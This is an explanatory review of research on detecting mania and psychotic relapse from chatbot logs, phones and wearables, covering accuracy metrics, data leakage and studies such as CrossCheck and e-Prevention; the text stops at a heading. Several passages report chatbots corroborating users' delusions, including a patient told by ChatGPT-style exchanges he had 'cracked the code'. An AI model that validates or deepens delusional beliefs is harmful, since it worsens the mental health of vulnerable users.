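# Detecting risk of mania or psychosis from how people use chatbots

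## What mania and psychosis are, and what a device can record of them

Digital detection of mania and psychosis is the attempt to recognise the start of an episode from how a person uses a device. Researchers have worked on it for more than a decade with phones and wristbands, mostly in people who already have a diagnosis. Chatbots add another kind of record, because the company that runs one can see when a user writes, how long each session lasts, how much the user types and how the wording changes from month to month. In principle, the company could notice that a user has stopped sleeping or that their messages have become strange, and change what the chatbot does.

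It is not known whether a detector built on chat histories could reliably identify mania or psychosis. No published study appears to have checked one against cases that a clinician had confirmed. The case for building one relies heavily on research on phones and wearables, and a finding from patients wearing a wristband may not hold for people typing to a chatbot.

### Mania and psychosis

Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, with less need for sleep. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) lists the usual signs: inflated self-worth, rapid talk that jumps from idea to idea, distractibility, reckless spending or sex, and sometimes a fixed false belief, such as that one is very famous or that a neighbour is spying. Hypomania is a milder form that disrupts daily life less. In bipolar disorder, periods of mania or hypomania alternate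 with periods of depression. About 37 million people worldwide, or 1 in 200, have the condition.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person may hold delusions (false beliefs that evidence does not shift), have hallucinations such as hearing voices, or think in such a disorganised way that their speech stops making sense. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes psychosis as a collection of symptoms with many possible causes, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs and lack of sleep. Between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, most often in their late teens to mid-20s. Schizophrenia, the illness most closely tied to psychosis, affects about 1 in 345 people worldwide according to WHO's *Schizophrenia* (2025), and at least a third of them recover fully. Mania and psychosis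 overlap, since a severe manic episode can include delusions.

A first psychotic episode usually builds slowly. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* describes a build-up of months or even years. Relapse, the return or marked worsening of symptoms in someone who has already been ill, can be much more abrupt. It is also common. *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents* (Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues, 2023) cites follow-up research in which just over half of people relapsed within three to four years of a first episode. Antipsychotic drugs lower the risk but do not remove it. *The ILIA study*, a trial protocol, cites relapse rates of 27% within ten months on these drugs and 61% on placebo.

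How abruptly relapse begins limits a detector's lead time, meaning how long before an episode it can give a warning. Wang, Gopal and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale*, pooled three drug trials in which 267 patients with schizophrenia relapsed, and traced each symptom backwards from the relapse. Delusions, suspiciousness, hallucinations, anxiety and three other symptoms began to worsen only 7 to 10 days beforehand. Earlier studies had suggested two to four weeks, but most relied on patients and relatives looking back, and people often notice in hindsight what they missed at the time.

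The argument for catching an episode early is strongest for first-episode psychosis. People commonly have symptoms for more than a year before they get treatment, according to NIMH. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* (Osugo and Howes, 2026) cites an umbrella review of 129 observational studies, covering more than 25,000 people, that linked a longer untreated period to worse symptoms, functioning and quality of life years later. Researchers still debate whether the delay causes the worse outcome, since an illness that develops slowly may be both harder to spot and harder to treat. TIPS, a Scandinavian programme, shortened the delay, and *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* reports effects on functioning ten years later. This evidence concerns the wait before a person's first treatment, so it does not show that spotting a relapse three days sooner would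 help. The argument is more direct for mania, because overspending and other reckless acts do their damage while the episode lasts.

Asking people how they are, instead of watching their behaviour, works less well as an episode grows because insight tends to fade. Insight means knowing that one is ill, recognising symptoms as symptoms and accepting that treatment might help. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, assessed 52 people in hospital with mania and found that more severe symptoms were strongly linked to less insight (a correlation of 0.81). They interviewed patients after about three weeks in hospital on average, when many had already calmed down, so the figures do not describe the peak of an episode. Psychosis shows a similar pattern. Among 443 first-episode patients, Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues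 (2026), in *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis*, found poorer insight in those who were more ill, and insight improved in just over half of patients during four weeks of treatment.

Part of the reason is that a person has to judge their own state with the same mind that the episode is disturbing. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient who later wrote of that time, "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". People may keep some insight for a short time after delusions begin to worsen. In a retrospective analysis of pooled trials, Wang and colleagues found that the score for delusions worsened by a full point, on average, nearly two days before the score for poor judgement and insight did.

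### From symptom to signal

Passive sensing means collecting data from a phone or wearable without the person having to do anything. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), a review of 57 studies of adults with bipolar disorder, is the fullest account of what such data show in mania. Chatbot logs are passive in the same sense. They contain usage signals (the timing, length, frequency and volume of a person's sessions) and the text itself, in which one can look for language drift, a change over time in the person's wording, topics or coherence.

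The middle column of the table below shows what researchers have recorded in patients. The right-hand column is inference.

| Symptom | Recorded with phones and wearables | What chatbot logs might show |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for sleep | Shorter sleep and earlier waking in mania | Messages through the night; a shorter daily gap without any |
| Pressured speech, sociability | More outgoing texts and longer calls in mania, though not in every study | More and longer messages; longer sessions |
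| Grandiose or persecutory ideas | Nothing direct | Talk of special powers, great discoveries or being watched |
| Disorganised thought | Nothing direct; some typing and voice measures | Text that loses its thread |
| Social withdrawal before psychosis | Time spent in one place | Unclear: use could rise or fall |

Of the signs in the table, sleep has the strongest support. Several studies in the review linked mania to shorter or earlier sleep, and lack of sleep is part of the diagnosis. However, chatbot logs are a poor measure of sleep. A message sent at 4 a.m. shows that the user was awake then, but a night without messages doesn't show that they slept, since they may have been watching a film or using another app.

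The evidence that people communicate more when manic is mixed. Some studies found that patients sent more texts and made longer calls when manic, but an analysis by Ludwig and colleagues, also covered in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, found no measure of phone contact that reliably distinguished manic periods from well ones. Findings on typing also conflict. In one small study, mania was associated with less use of the backspace key, but in a larger one, the heaviest users of that key had higher mania ratings. The studies of texts and calls measured contact with other people, so they don't show whether someone in a manic episode also writes more to a chatbot.

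Chatbot providers can see what users write, which phone researchers mostly could not, and a user may type out a delusion that no motion sensor could detect. The case from Shah and Morrin covers nearly every row of the table. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. His speech became rapid and hard to interrupt. His partner reported long, emotionally intense conversations with ChatGPT, and in the transcript he wrote of having "cracked the code" and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. Towards the end, probably once he was already in the emergency department, he asked about mania. The doctors considered the drugs the more likely cause and could not say whether the chatbot had contributed. The case is a very good illustration of what a log can contain, but a single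 case cannot show how often such logs come from people who are well.

Many people who are well write at 3 a.m., send very long messages or draft novels about secret agents. Most designs therefore compare people with their own personal baseline, an estimate of what is normal for them based on their earlier data, instead of with other people. Writing at 3 a.m. four nights running would be a departure from baseline for a schoolteacher who had just started doing it, but not for a nurse who works nights. When the departure crosses a set threshold, the system raises a flag, meaning that it now treats the user's signals as a warning.

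A baseline has to be learned from a long enough period of ordinary life, which studies have often not recorded. *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring in psychosis* (Bladon, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) examined 203 studies, more than half of which had collected data for under a week. A chatbot provider may hold years of history for a regular user, but it holds nothing useful for someone who has just joined. If someone signs up during an episode, the system will learn the episode as normal.

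### Three different things to detect

"Detecting psychosis from chatbot use" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them does not transfer automatically to the others.

Nearly all the clinical research addresses relapse in people with a known diagnosis. The bipolar review took only studies that included people with diagnosed bipolar disorder. In the psychosis studies that Bladon and colleagues gathered, the typical participant had been ill for 14 years, among studies that reported length of illness. Researchers who work with such patients know whom to watch, can often learn what a patient's last episode looked like, and have a clinic to call. Even so, they have done little forecasting. Only 9 of the 57 bipolar studies measured changes before an episode began, and most of the others related the data to the mood state a person was already in.

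A first episode is harder to detect in a person with no diagnosis. The provider has no earlier episode to compare with, no clinician involved and a vast number of users who will never become ill. Gleeson and colleagues left out studies of people thought to be at risk of a first psychosis, so their findings on warning signs do not cover this group. Yet it may be the group for whom chatbots matter most. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of more than 215,000 patients at a US medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use was neutral. The search could find only cases in which a clinician had mentioned AI in the records, so the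 true number is probably higher. Most of these patients were not new to psychiatry, as 24 of the 28 had already had some kind of outpatient treatment. People who develop a first psychosis often have a history of other mental health problems, but a chatbot provider would usually not know about it.

The remaining target is a delusional conversation. Detecting one doesn't require deciding whether the user has an illness. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had a language model label all 391,562 messages using a list of 28 codes, and it marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed moderately with the researchers, about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers prefer the term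 "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

This target best fits what a provider can observe. But Moore and colleagues built their tool to describe conversations and say it is not meant to detect delusional ones in general. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their data cannot show how often the tool would apply the same labels to a fantasy writer or a person of unusual but settled faith.

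### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a system watches 100 people, of whom 10 are entering an episode. The numbers here are invented.

| | Entering an episode | Not entering one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose a system screens 100 people, 10 of whom are true cases. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. If it flags 8 of the 10, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If it flags 18 of the 90 non-cases and leaves 72 unflagged, its specificity is also 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are true cases. In this example it is 8 of 26, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, which is how common true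 cases are in the group, and it falls further when cases are rarer than 1 in 10.

Many papers instead report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most systems give each person a risk score and flag those above a cut-off. Pairing each of the 10 cases with each of the 90 non-cases makes 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the case has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on any cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a provider cannot work out from it how many flags will be wrong. One mania model in the bipolar review had an AUROC of 0.88 but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.25. An F1 score that low means that precision, recall or both were 25% or lower.

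Accuracy figures can also be too high because of data leakage, which happens when a model's training includes information it would not have in real use. A phone study might collect 200 days of data from each of 50 people. If the researchers shuffle all the days together and hold some back for testing, the same people appear in both the training and the test data. A model can then do well by learning to recognise people. If Anna was manic on most of her days, it only has to identify her typing. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) credits Saeb and colleagues with showing how badly this can understate a model's errors. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect in voice recordings from Parkinson's disease research, where the faulty split added between 0.11 and 0.20 to the AUROC. With a proper split, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.78,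 so the signal was real but considerably weaker than it had seemed.

Leakage can also occur when a model trains on data recorded later than the data it is tested on. A model trained on a patient's data from June and tested on data from March has had access to what came after the March episode, such as a new medicine or a hospital stay. A live system can't use data from the future. Leakage is widespread. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

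A fair test therefore uses people who were not in the training data, and records from a later period. A system with personal baselines may still use each new person's history from before the days being tested. A test on a separate group, gathered by another team or in another place, is better still. None of the prediction models in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* had been tested this way.

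## How well phones and wearables predict psychotic relapse

Phones and smartwatches pick up a weak signal before a psychotic relapse. Several research groups have found that unusual behavior is more frequent in the weeks before a patient relapses than at other times. Nobody has yet turned this into a warning system that a clinic could rely on. In the most realistic tests so far, at least nine out of ten warnings were false alarms.

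*Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to January 2026. The researchers screened 13,748 abstracts and found ten studies that used machine learning to detect relapse, with 7 to 268 participants each. In the studies that reported an AUROC, it ranged from about 0.63 to 0.78.

The review's abstract gives "specificity (or precision)" as 0.06 to 0.88, which is easy to misread because the range mixes two measures. In the results table, specificity runs from 0.71 to 0.88. The 0.06 is a precision, meaning that only 6 in 100 flags were correct.

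The ten studies are also less independent than they look. Four analysed the same patients, from a New York trial called CrossCheck, and three analysed patients from e-Prevention, a smartwatch project in Athens. The other three used Facebook posts, other social media or internet searches, so almost all the machine-learning evidence on sensors and relapse comes from two groups of patients. The lowest AUROC (0.63, from sleep data) and the highest (0.78, from movement and heart rate) came from two teams analysing the same ten e-Prevention patients.

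There are so few datasets partly because recording enough relapses takes a long time. Bladon and colleagues reviewed 203 studies of passive data, and only two had recorded patients for more than a year. In *Clinical Utility of Wearable Sensors and Patient-Reported Surveys in Patients With Schizophrenia*, researchers in Alabama looked for signs of relapse but followed stable outpatients for only four months and saw too few relapses to analyse.

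Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, called the accuracy of the wearable studies moderate, with a best AUROC of 0.77. Ricci, Sarni and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, searched for studies up to March 2026 and included brain recordings, blood tests and scans as well as digital data. They concluded that no marker was accurate enough to guide routine treatment.

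### From the first pilots to CrossCheck

Relapses are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Many researchers have instead used anomaly detection, in which a model learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it.

In an early pilot by Barnett and colleagues (2018), 15 patients with schizophrenia used the Beiwe app for three months, and five relapsed. Anomalies in movement and social behaviour became significantly more common as a relapse approached, as Zhou, Lamichhane and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Psychotic Relapse in Schizophrenia With Mobile Sensor Data*. Henson and colleagues (2021) then used anomalies to identify which patients had relapsed. However, Lamichhane, Zhou and Sano (2022), in *Psychotic Relapse Prediction in Schizophrenia Patients*, point out that this gives a clinic nothing to act on, because it doesn't warn of an imminent relapse. Cohen and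 colleagues (2023) ran a prospective study at three sites in two countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ghelfi and colleagues excluded studies that used only traditional statistics, which is probably why the Barnett, Henson and Cohen papers are not among their ten.

CrossCheck collected much more data. The trial enrolled 149 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had needed hospital or crisis care in the previous year, and assigned 62 to carry an Android phone for 12 months. An app recorded movement, location, calls, texts, app use and screen use. It also used the microphone to detect nearby conversation, and estimated sleep from light, sound, stillness and phone use. The researchers defined relapse as a psychiatric hospital stay, a marked increase in care together with worse symptoms, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury, or violence.

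### How an autoencoder flags an unusual day

Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data*, built what they describe as the first models to look for warning signs of relapse using passive data alone. (Barnett's pilot had also used patients' answers to surveys.) They had enough data from 60 CrossCheck patients, 18 of whom relapsed. Their best model was an autoencoder, a type of encoder-decoder network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild them. It works like this:

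1. Each hour of phone data becomes a row of numbers, such as minutes of conversation, texts sent and distance travelled.
2. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the row into a summary. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original row from that summary.
3. The network trains only on "days of relative health", meaning days outside the 30 days before a relapse. It adjusts itself until the rebuilt rows match the real ones as closely as possible. It gets good at common patterns and stays bad at rare ones.
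4. For each new hour, the researchers subtract the rebuilt row from the real one to get a set of errors, *e*. They then calculate how unusual those errors are, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance: √((*e* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*)). Here *μ* is the average error on healthy days that the network did not train on, and Σ describes how those errors vary and rise or fall together. An error counts for more if the network usually rebuilds that measure well.
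5. The average over the day's hours is the day's anomaly score. If it exceeds the threshold for that patient, the model flags the day.

Suppose a patient's phone is almost always still, with its screen off, at 3 a.m. The network rebuilds the data for that hour accurately, so the score is low. If one night the phone records a long walk, twenty texts and an hour of conversation at that time, the rebuilt row will differ a lot from the real one and the score will rise. The network isn't trained to recognize relapse, so a holiday or a new job could raise the score just as much.

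The model flagged a median of 25% of days in the month before a relapse (sensitivity 0.25) and 12% of other days (specificity 0.88), so it flagged days 108% more often before a relapse. At those rates, a patient would have seven or eight flagged days in the month before a relapse and three or four in an ordinary month. Results varied widely. The middle half of the specificity figures ran from 0.14 to 0.96, so in some cases the model flagged most ordinary days.

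The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers set each patient's threshold using data from some of that patient's days before a relapse, which a clinic could do only for someone who had already relapsed while carrying the phone. They measured accuracy only in the 18 patients who relapsed and used data from the other 42 for training, so the study doesn't show how often the model would flag people who stay well. Lamichhane and colleagues add that the model probably trained on days that came after some of the test days.

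The study provides little evidence of how far ahead a relapse could be detected. The rate of anomalies was already higher a month before relapse and then stayed roughly level. Adler and colleagues caution that their method might produce a level rate in a window of any length, because they tuned it to find differences within the chosen window. In the drug trials that Wang and colleagues pooled, symptoms began to worsen only 7 to 10 days before a relapse. If the same was true in this study, many of the 30 days before relapse may have been ordinary, which would partly explain the low sensitivity.

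### Why most flags are false

Relapse is so rare that even a fairly specific model produces mostly false alarms. All the CrossCheck patients had needed urgent care within the past year, yet only 726 (3.6%) of the 20,137 days that Adler and colleagues analysed fell in the 30 days before a relapse. Their paper mistakenly gives this share as 0.037%, and Ghelfi and colleagues give 3.7%.

Over 1,000 days with that mix, a system with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.88 would flag 9 of the 36 days before a relapse and about 116 of the other 964. Only 7% of its flags would be right, compared with 3.6% if it flagged days at random.

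Two later CrossCheck studies came closer to real use. Lamichhane and colleagues trained a neural network on hourly data from six sensors, while Zhou and colleagues used measures of how far each day departed from typical routines. Both teams tested their models on each patient in turn after training on all the others. The models used four weeks of data at a time to predict the week ahead, and a flag counted as correct if a relapse followed within a month.

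The table below shows the results. The figures for the neural network and the combined model are the ones Ghelfi and colleagues list. The last column is calculated from recall and precision, assuming that about 4% of weeks were near a relapse.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Share of weeks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Lamichhane and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.06 | About 50% |
| Routine-based model (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.06 | About 40% |
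| The two combined | 0.56 | 0.10 | About 20% |

A recall of 0.77 is much less impressive if the network flags half of all weeks, because flagging weeks by coin toss would catch half of the weeks before a relapse. For half of the network's flags to be correct at the same recall, its specificity would have to rise from about 50% to about 97%.

Rarity also makes these models hard to train. Lamichhane and colleagues scored theirs with F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight:

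F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

The network scored 0 when the researchers trained it on all the available weeks, probably because a model that never predicts relapse is right about 96% of the time. It began to work only when they discarded most of the ordinary weeks, so that half of the training examples came from before a relapse. The score then rose to 0.10, and to 0.21 when they chose the ordinary weeks from patients whose social functioning was similar to the test patient's. Training on a half-and-half mix may be one reason the network flags so many weeks when relapse is rare.

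The choice of test data can change a score as much as the choice of model. The same network scored 0.21 across all 63 patients but 0.52 on a test set limited to patients who had relapsed and a fifth of their ordinary data. An earlier CrossCheck model scored 0.28, but its developers had shuffled the data before testing the model, which allowed the kind of leakage that inflates accuracy.

Jean, Guay Hottin and Orban (2025), in *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data*, found a related problem when they used CrossCheck data to forecast how patients would rate themselves on ten states, such as feeling calm or hearing voices. Measures that ignored how rare some answers were made the models look better than they were. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 58% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%. Forecasts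 a week ahead were only slightly worse than same-day ones. The same patients appeared in the training and test data, which may have inflated the scores.

### What changes before a relapse

No single change comes before every relapse. In another CrossCheck analysis that Ghelfi and colleagues cover, Buck and colleagues found that patients sent and received fewer texts and made shorter calls as relapse approached. Zhou and colleagues sorted all the patients' days into nine typical routines and checked which ones preceded a relapse. They had data for 24 of the 27 relapses and saw a change before 11 of those 24. Most often, the phone's sensors recorded almost nothing, and the researchers suspect that patients had switched their phones off. When there was no such drop in recording, they found no notable change in any single measure.

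Whether a model flags a phone that stops sending data depends on how researchers fill the gaps. Zhou and colleagues filled them with zeros, which made a phone with no data stand out. Adler and colleagues filled hours without any data mostly with average values, and their model was less likely to flag days with many such hours. A chatbot provider would similarly have to choose how to treat periods when a user stops writing.

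Adler and colleagues also examined four patients who relapsed more than once, looking for a personal pattern that recurred with each relapse. Three of the four had at least one measure that shifted clearly, but the measures differed from person to person. One patient unlocked his phone more, received more calls and was around more conversation. Another moved less and had longer recorded sleep.

The sensor data did not always match the clinical notes. The man whose phone recorded longer sleep was barely sleeping, according to the notes on one of his relapses. A woman's phone recorded more conversations before all three of her relapses, although she had mostly stopped speaking by the second. The app could not distinguish the patient's voice from other voices nearby, and it could record lying still in a dark, quiet room as sleep.

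Movement can change in either direction. Smyrnis and colleagues describe a CrossCheck patient who abruptly stopped spending time at a location that was probably home, just as the first symptoms appeared. Other researchers have linked severe withdrawal to more time at home. A model that tests for the same change in everyone will miss some of these patients, while one that flags any change will raise more false alarms.

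### Smartwatches in Athens

A smartwatch can record heart rate, and its data don't depend on how much someone uses their phone. In e-Prevention, 38 patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder wore a Samsung watch for up to 26 months. This project produced the highest accuracy figures in the field. Ghelfi and colleagues report that Tsakmaki and colleagues trained personal models for seven patients on variation in the time between heartbeats, with recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.98. In a second sample of 30 patients, recall fell to 0.85 and precision to 0.76.

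Even the lower figures are far better than any from CrossCheck, but there are reasons to doubt that they would hold up in daily use. Seven patients is very few. The researchers repeatedly split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing, which, with a personal model, can put neighbouring stretches of the same relapse in both sets. The precision is also hard to reconcile with how rare relapse is. If relapse data made up 4% of the second sample, a precision of 0.76 at that recall would require a specificity of about 99%. More likely, relapse periods made up a much larger share of the test data than they do of ordinary life.

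The full e-Prevention dataset looks less promising. *Smartwatch-Derived Digital Phenotypes Relate to Psychopathology Dimensions* (Garyfalli, Kalisperakis et al., 2025) compared a total of 740 months of watch data with monthly symptom interviews. The time between patients' heartbeats varied less during sleep when their delusions and hallucinations were worse, and they moved less during the day when they were more withdrawn. Each measure accounted for only about 1% to 4% of the variation in symptom scores. Some of these links may be due to chance, because the study made 100 exploratory comparisons without correcting for how many there were.

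Garyfalli and colleagues consider relapse prediction too inaccurate so far for clinical use. They suggest this is partly because "relapse" covers many combinations of symptoms and behaviour. A model might predict particular symptoms better, although the weak associations in their data give limited support for this.

### CONNECT

CONNECT, a much larger study under way in the UK, began recruiting in March 2024. It aims to enrol 1,100 people with schizophrenia or a related diagnosis through health services in six areas. Participants must have had an acute episode in the past two years but no relapse in the past 12 weeks. They answer daily questions in an app while their phone and a watch collect passive data. The researchers plan to use both kinds of data to estimate a person's short-term risk of relapse. The finished system would alert the person, their clinical team or both, according to *Using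 Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*.

CONNECT could be large enough to build a model on some patients and test it properly on others. In CrossCheck, 20 of 63 patients relapsed over about a year. If CONNECT participants relapse at a similar rate, around 350 would relapse in the same time.

CONNECT does not appear to have published any predictive results yet. In April 2026, its researchers described the algorithm as still under development, in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, a study mainly of patients' opinions. They have published a pilot of the watches, which gives an idea of how much data the algorithm may be missing. In that pilot, *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis*, Bladon, Ainsworth and colleagues (2026) followed 105 early participants, most of whom chose one of three devices. The figures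 below are medians.

| Device | Days with any heart rate data | Days with any sleep data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit | 80% | 49% |
| Apple Watch | 49% | 24% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch | 31% | 5% |

The researchers often could not tell whether a gap in the data meant that someone had taken the watch off or that the upload had failed. A new Samsung privacy policy blocked data from some of the watches, and a formatting error in 98% of the Samsung sleep records made it impossible to work out how long people had slept.

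The team stopped using the Samsung watch, though it was the most popular of the three devices. Its users included the largest share of Black participants and of people from the most deprived areas. The researchers acknowledge that dropping it could make the study less representative, and the eventual algorithm might then work less well for those groups.

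## How well phones and wearables predict bipolar episodes

Published results for bipolar disorder look much better than those for psychosis. Several models that detect mania or hypomania from wristband data have an AUROC above 0.95, while no relapse model in the psychosis review by Ghelfi and colleagues got above 0.78. Much of the difference is probably because the best bipolar models mainly recognise episodes that have already begun. Attempts to forecast an episode a week or more ahead have been far less accurate.

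Most of these studies are also small. Of the 57 studies in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, 34 had 50 or fewer participants and 24 followed patients for 100 days or less. Many patients go a year or more without a manic episode, so a small, short study may record only a few.

### Recognising an episode and forecasting one

Many papers use "prediction" both for recognising an episode (detecting that a patient is manic now) and for forecasting one (giving a warning while the patient is still well).

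Next-day prediction is mostly a matter of recognizing episodes that have already begun. Suppose a patient is manic from 1 to 14 March, and each evening a model predicts whether she will be manic the next day. Only the prediction on the last evening of February is a forecast of a new episode. On the following 13 evenings she is already manic, and the model will be right if it detects the mania and predicts that it will continue.

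Some studies instead estimate long-term risk. Esaki and colleagues, whose work the review covers, measured the light in the bedrooms of more than 100 Japanese patients for a week, then followed up with the patients one and two years later. Manic and hypomanic episodes were more likely in patients whose bedrooms averaged at least 3 lux at night. A doctor might use that to decide which patients to watch, but it doesn't predict when an episode will start.

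Phones and wearables can recognise bipolar episodes fairly well, at least in small groups. According to the review, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues recognised mania from the voices of 28 outpatients on the phone with an AUROC of 0.89. Côté-Allard and colleagues used a day of wristband data to distinguish mania from normal mood in 47 inpatients with 91.6% accuracy. Models do worse on people whose data they were not trained on. Pan and colleagues analysed the speech of 21 inpatients and reached an AUROC of 0.886 when they classified within individuals, but 0.727 across individuals.

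Recognizing an episode that has already begun can still be useful, because patients often lose insight as the episode develops and many see a clinician only every few months. A chatbot that only had to respond differently during an episode might not need a forecast.

### Sleep and the body clock

Lim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients*, report some of the highest figures in the field for predicting mood episodes. They analysed Fitbit records from 168 young Korean patients, 111 with bipolar disorder and the rest with major depression. Their model uses only the times when patients slept and woke, which the researchers turned into ten measures of sleep and two of the body clock. For each measure they calculated an average, a standard deviation (how widely the values spread) and a z-score (how far a day's value is from what is usual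 for that patient).

The most useful of the 36 features was the z-score for circadian phase, the timing of the body clock. Measuring phase directly takes repeated samples of saliva or blood, so the researchers estimated it. They assumed that patients were in ordinary indoor light (250 lux) while awake and in darkness while asleep, and fed this pattern of light into a mathematical model of the body clock that simulates the daily rise and fall of core body temperature. They took the phase to be seven hours before the lowest temperature, which is roughly when the body begins to release melatonin in the evening.

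If a patient's simulated temperature is usually lowest at 4 a.m., for example, her phase is 9 p.m. If she starts getting up much earlier, the morning light gradually shifts the simulated clock earlier, and her phase might move to 7.30 p.m. In the study, an earlier phase than usual was associated with mania and a later one with depression. Hypomania was not clearly associated with either, perhaps because 20 of the 39 hypomanic episodes had mixed features.

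Some biological evidence supports this pattern. Lim and colleagues cite research on patients with bipolar disorder that found that daily rhythms in clock-gene activity and the hormone cortisol ran about seven hours early in mania and four to five hours late in depression. This doesn't prove that a shifted clock causes episodes. *Interoceptive-autonomic pathways in mood state transitions in bipolar disorder*, a 2026 review, cautions that a change can come first without being the cause. A detector could use the shift even if it doesn't cause episodes, provided that it came early enough.

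The bipolar review reports two sets of AUROCs for this model because Lim and colleagues tested it in two ways. First they trained it on a random 80% of all patients' days and tested it on the other 20%. Days from the same episode could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Then they trained it on one 60-day stretch from each patient and tested it on that patient's later days. They also tried 30-day stretches.

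| Test | Depression | Mania | Hypomania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of days | 0.925 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Later days, after 60 days of training data | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Later days, after 30 days of training data | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The result for mania hardly changed, which is encouraging, but neither test used new people. The researchers chose each training stretch so that, where possible, the patient was ill for half of it. They describe the method as predicting a patient's later episodes once the model has data from around the first. It would therefore suit a clinic that had already recorded a patient through one episode, but not a chatbot company looking for a first episode.

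The test also included very few manic episodes. Patients had 21 during the whole study, and manic days made up 0.63% of the 44,787 days analysed, or about 282 days. Even if the Fitbits recorded the start of every episode, at most 21 of those 282 days were first days. A model that did no better than chance on the first days but identified the other manic days perfectly would still have an AUROC of about 0.96. The published figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can warn of mania before it begins.

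Because manic days are rare, there would also be many false alarms. An AUROC of 0.98 is compatible with, for example, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Over 10,000 days with the same share of mania, a system with those rates would flag 57 of the 63 manic days and about 500 other days, so about one flag in ten would be correct.

The sleep-based model may also look more accurate than it is. Psychiatrists interviewed the patients every 12 weeks and dated any episodes in hindsight, and patients may partly date an episode by when their sleep changed. Most manic episodes also coincided with a change of medication, and drugs can alter sleep. The researchers showed that their depression model still worked when medication had not changed, but they could not check this for mania because only one manic episode occurred without a medication change. Finally, 256 of the 425 patients in the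 Fitbit study recorded fewer than 30 complete nights, so the results describe the patients who wore the device most consistently.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of impending mood episode recurrence using real-time digital phenotypes*, tried to predict recurrences three days ahead instead of one. They used wearables and phones to follow patients with bipolar disorder or major depression at eight Korean hospitals, and 135 of the 495 patients they recruited had a recurrence. The review gives AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98, but the paper's abstract reports slightly lower values of 0.937 for major depression, 0.957 for mania and 0.963 for hypomania. Steps taken in the hours before sunrise helped predict all three.

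The paper by Lee and colleagues doesn't independently support the findings of Lim and colleagues, because both teams drew on the same Korean cohort and neither team tested its model on outside data. Lee and colleagues also had to exclude almost half of their sample because of missing data.

### Detecting mania with a Fitbit

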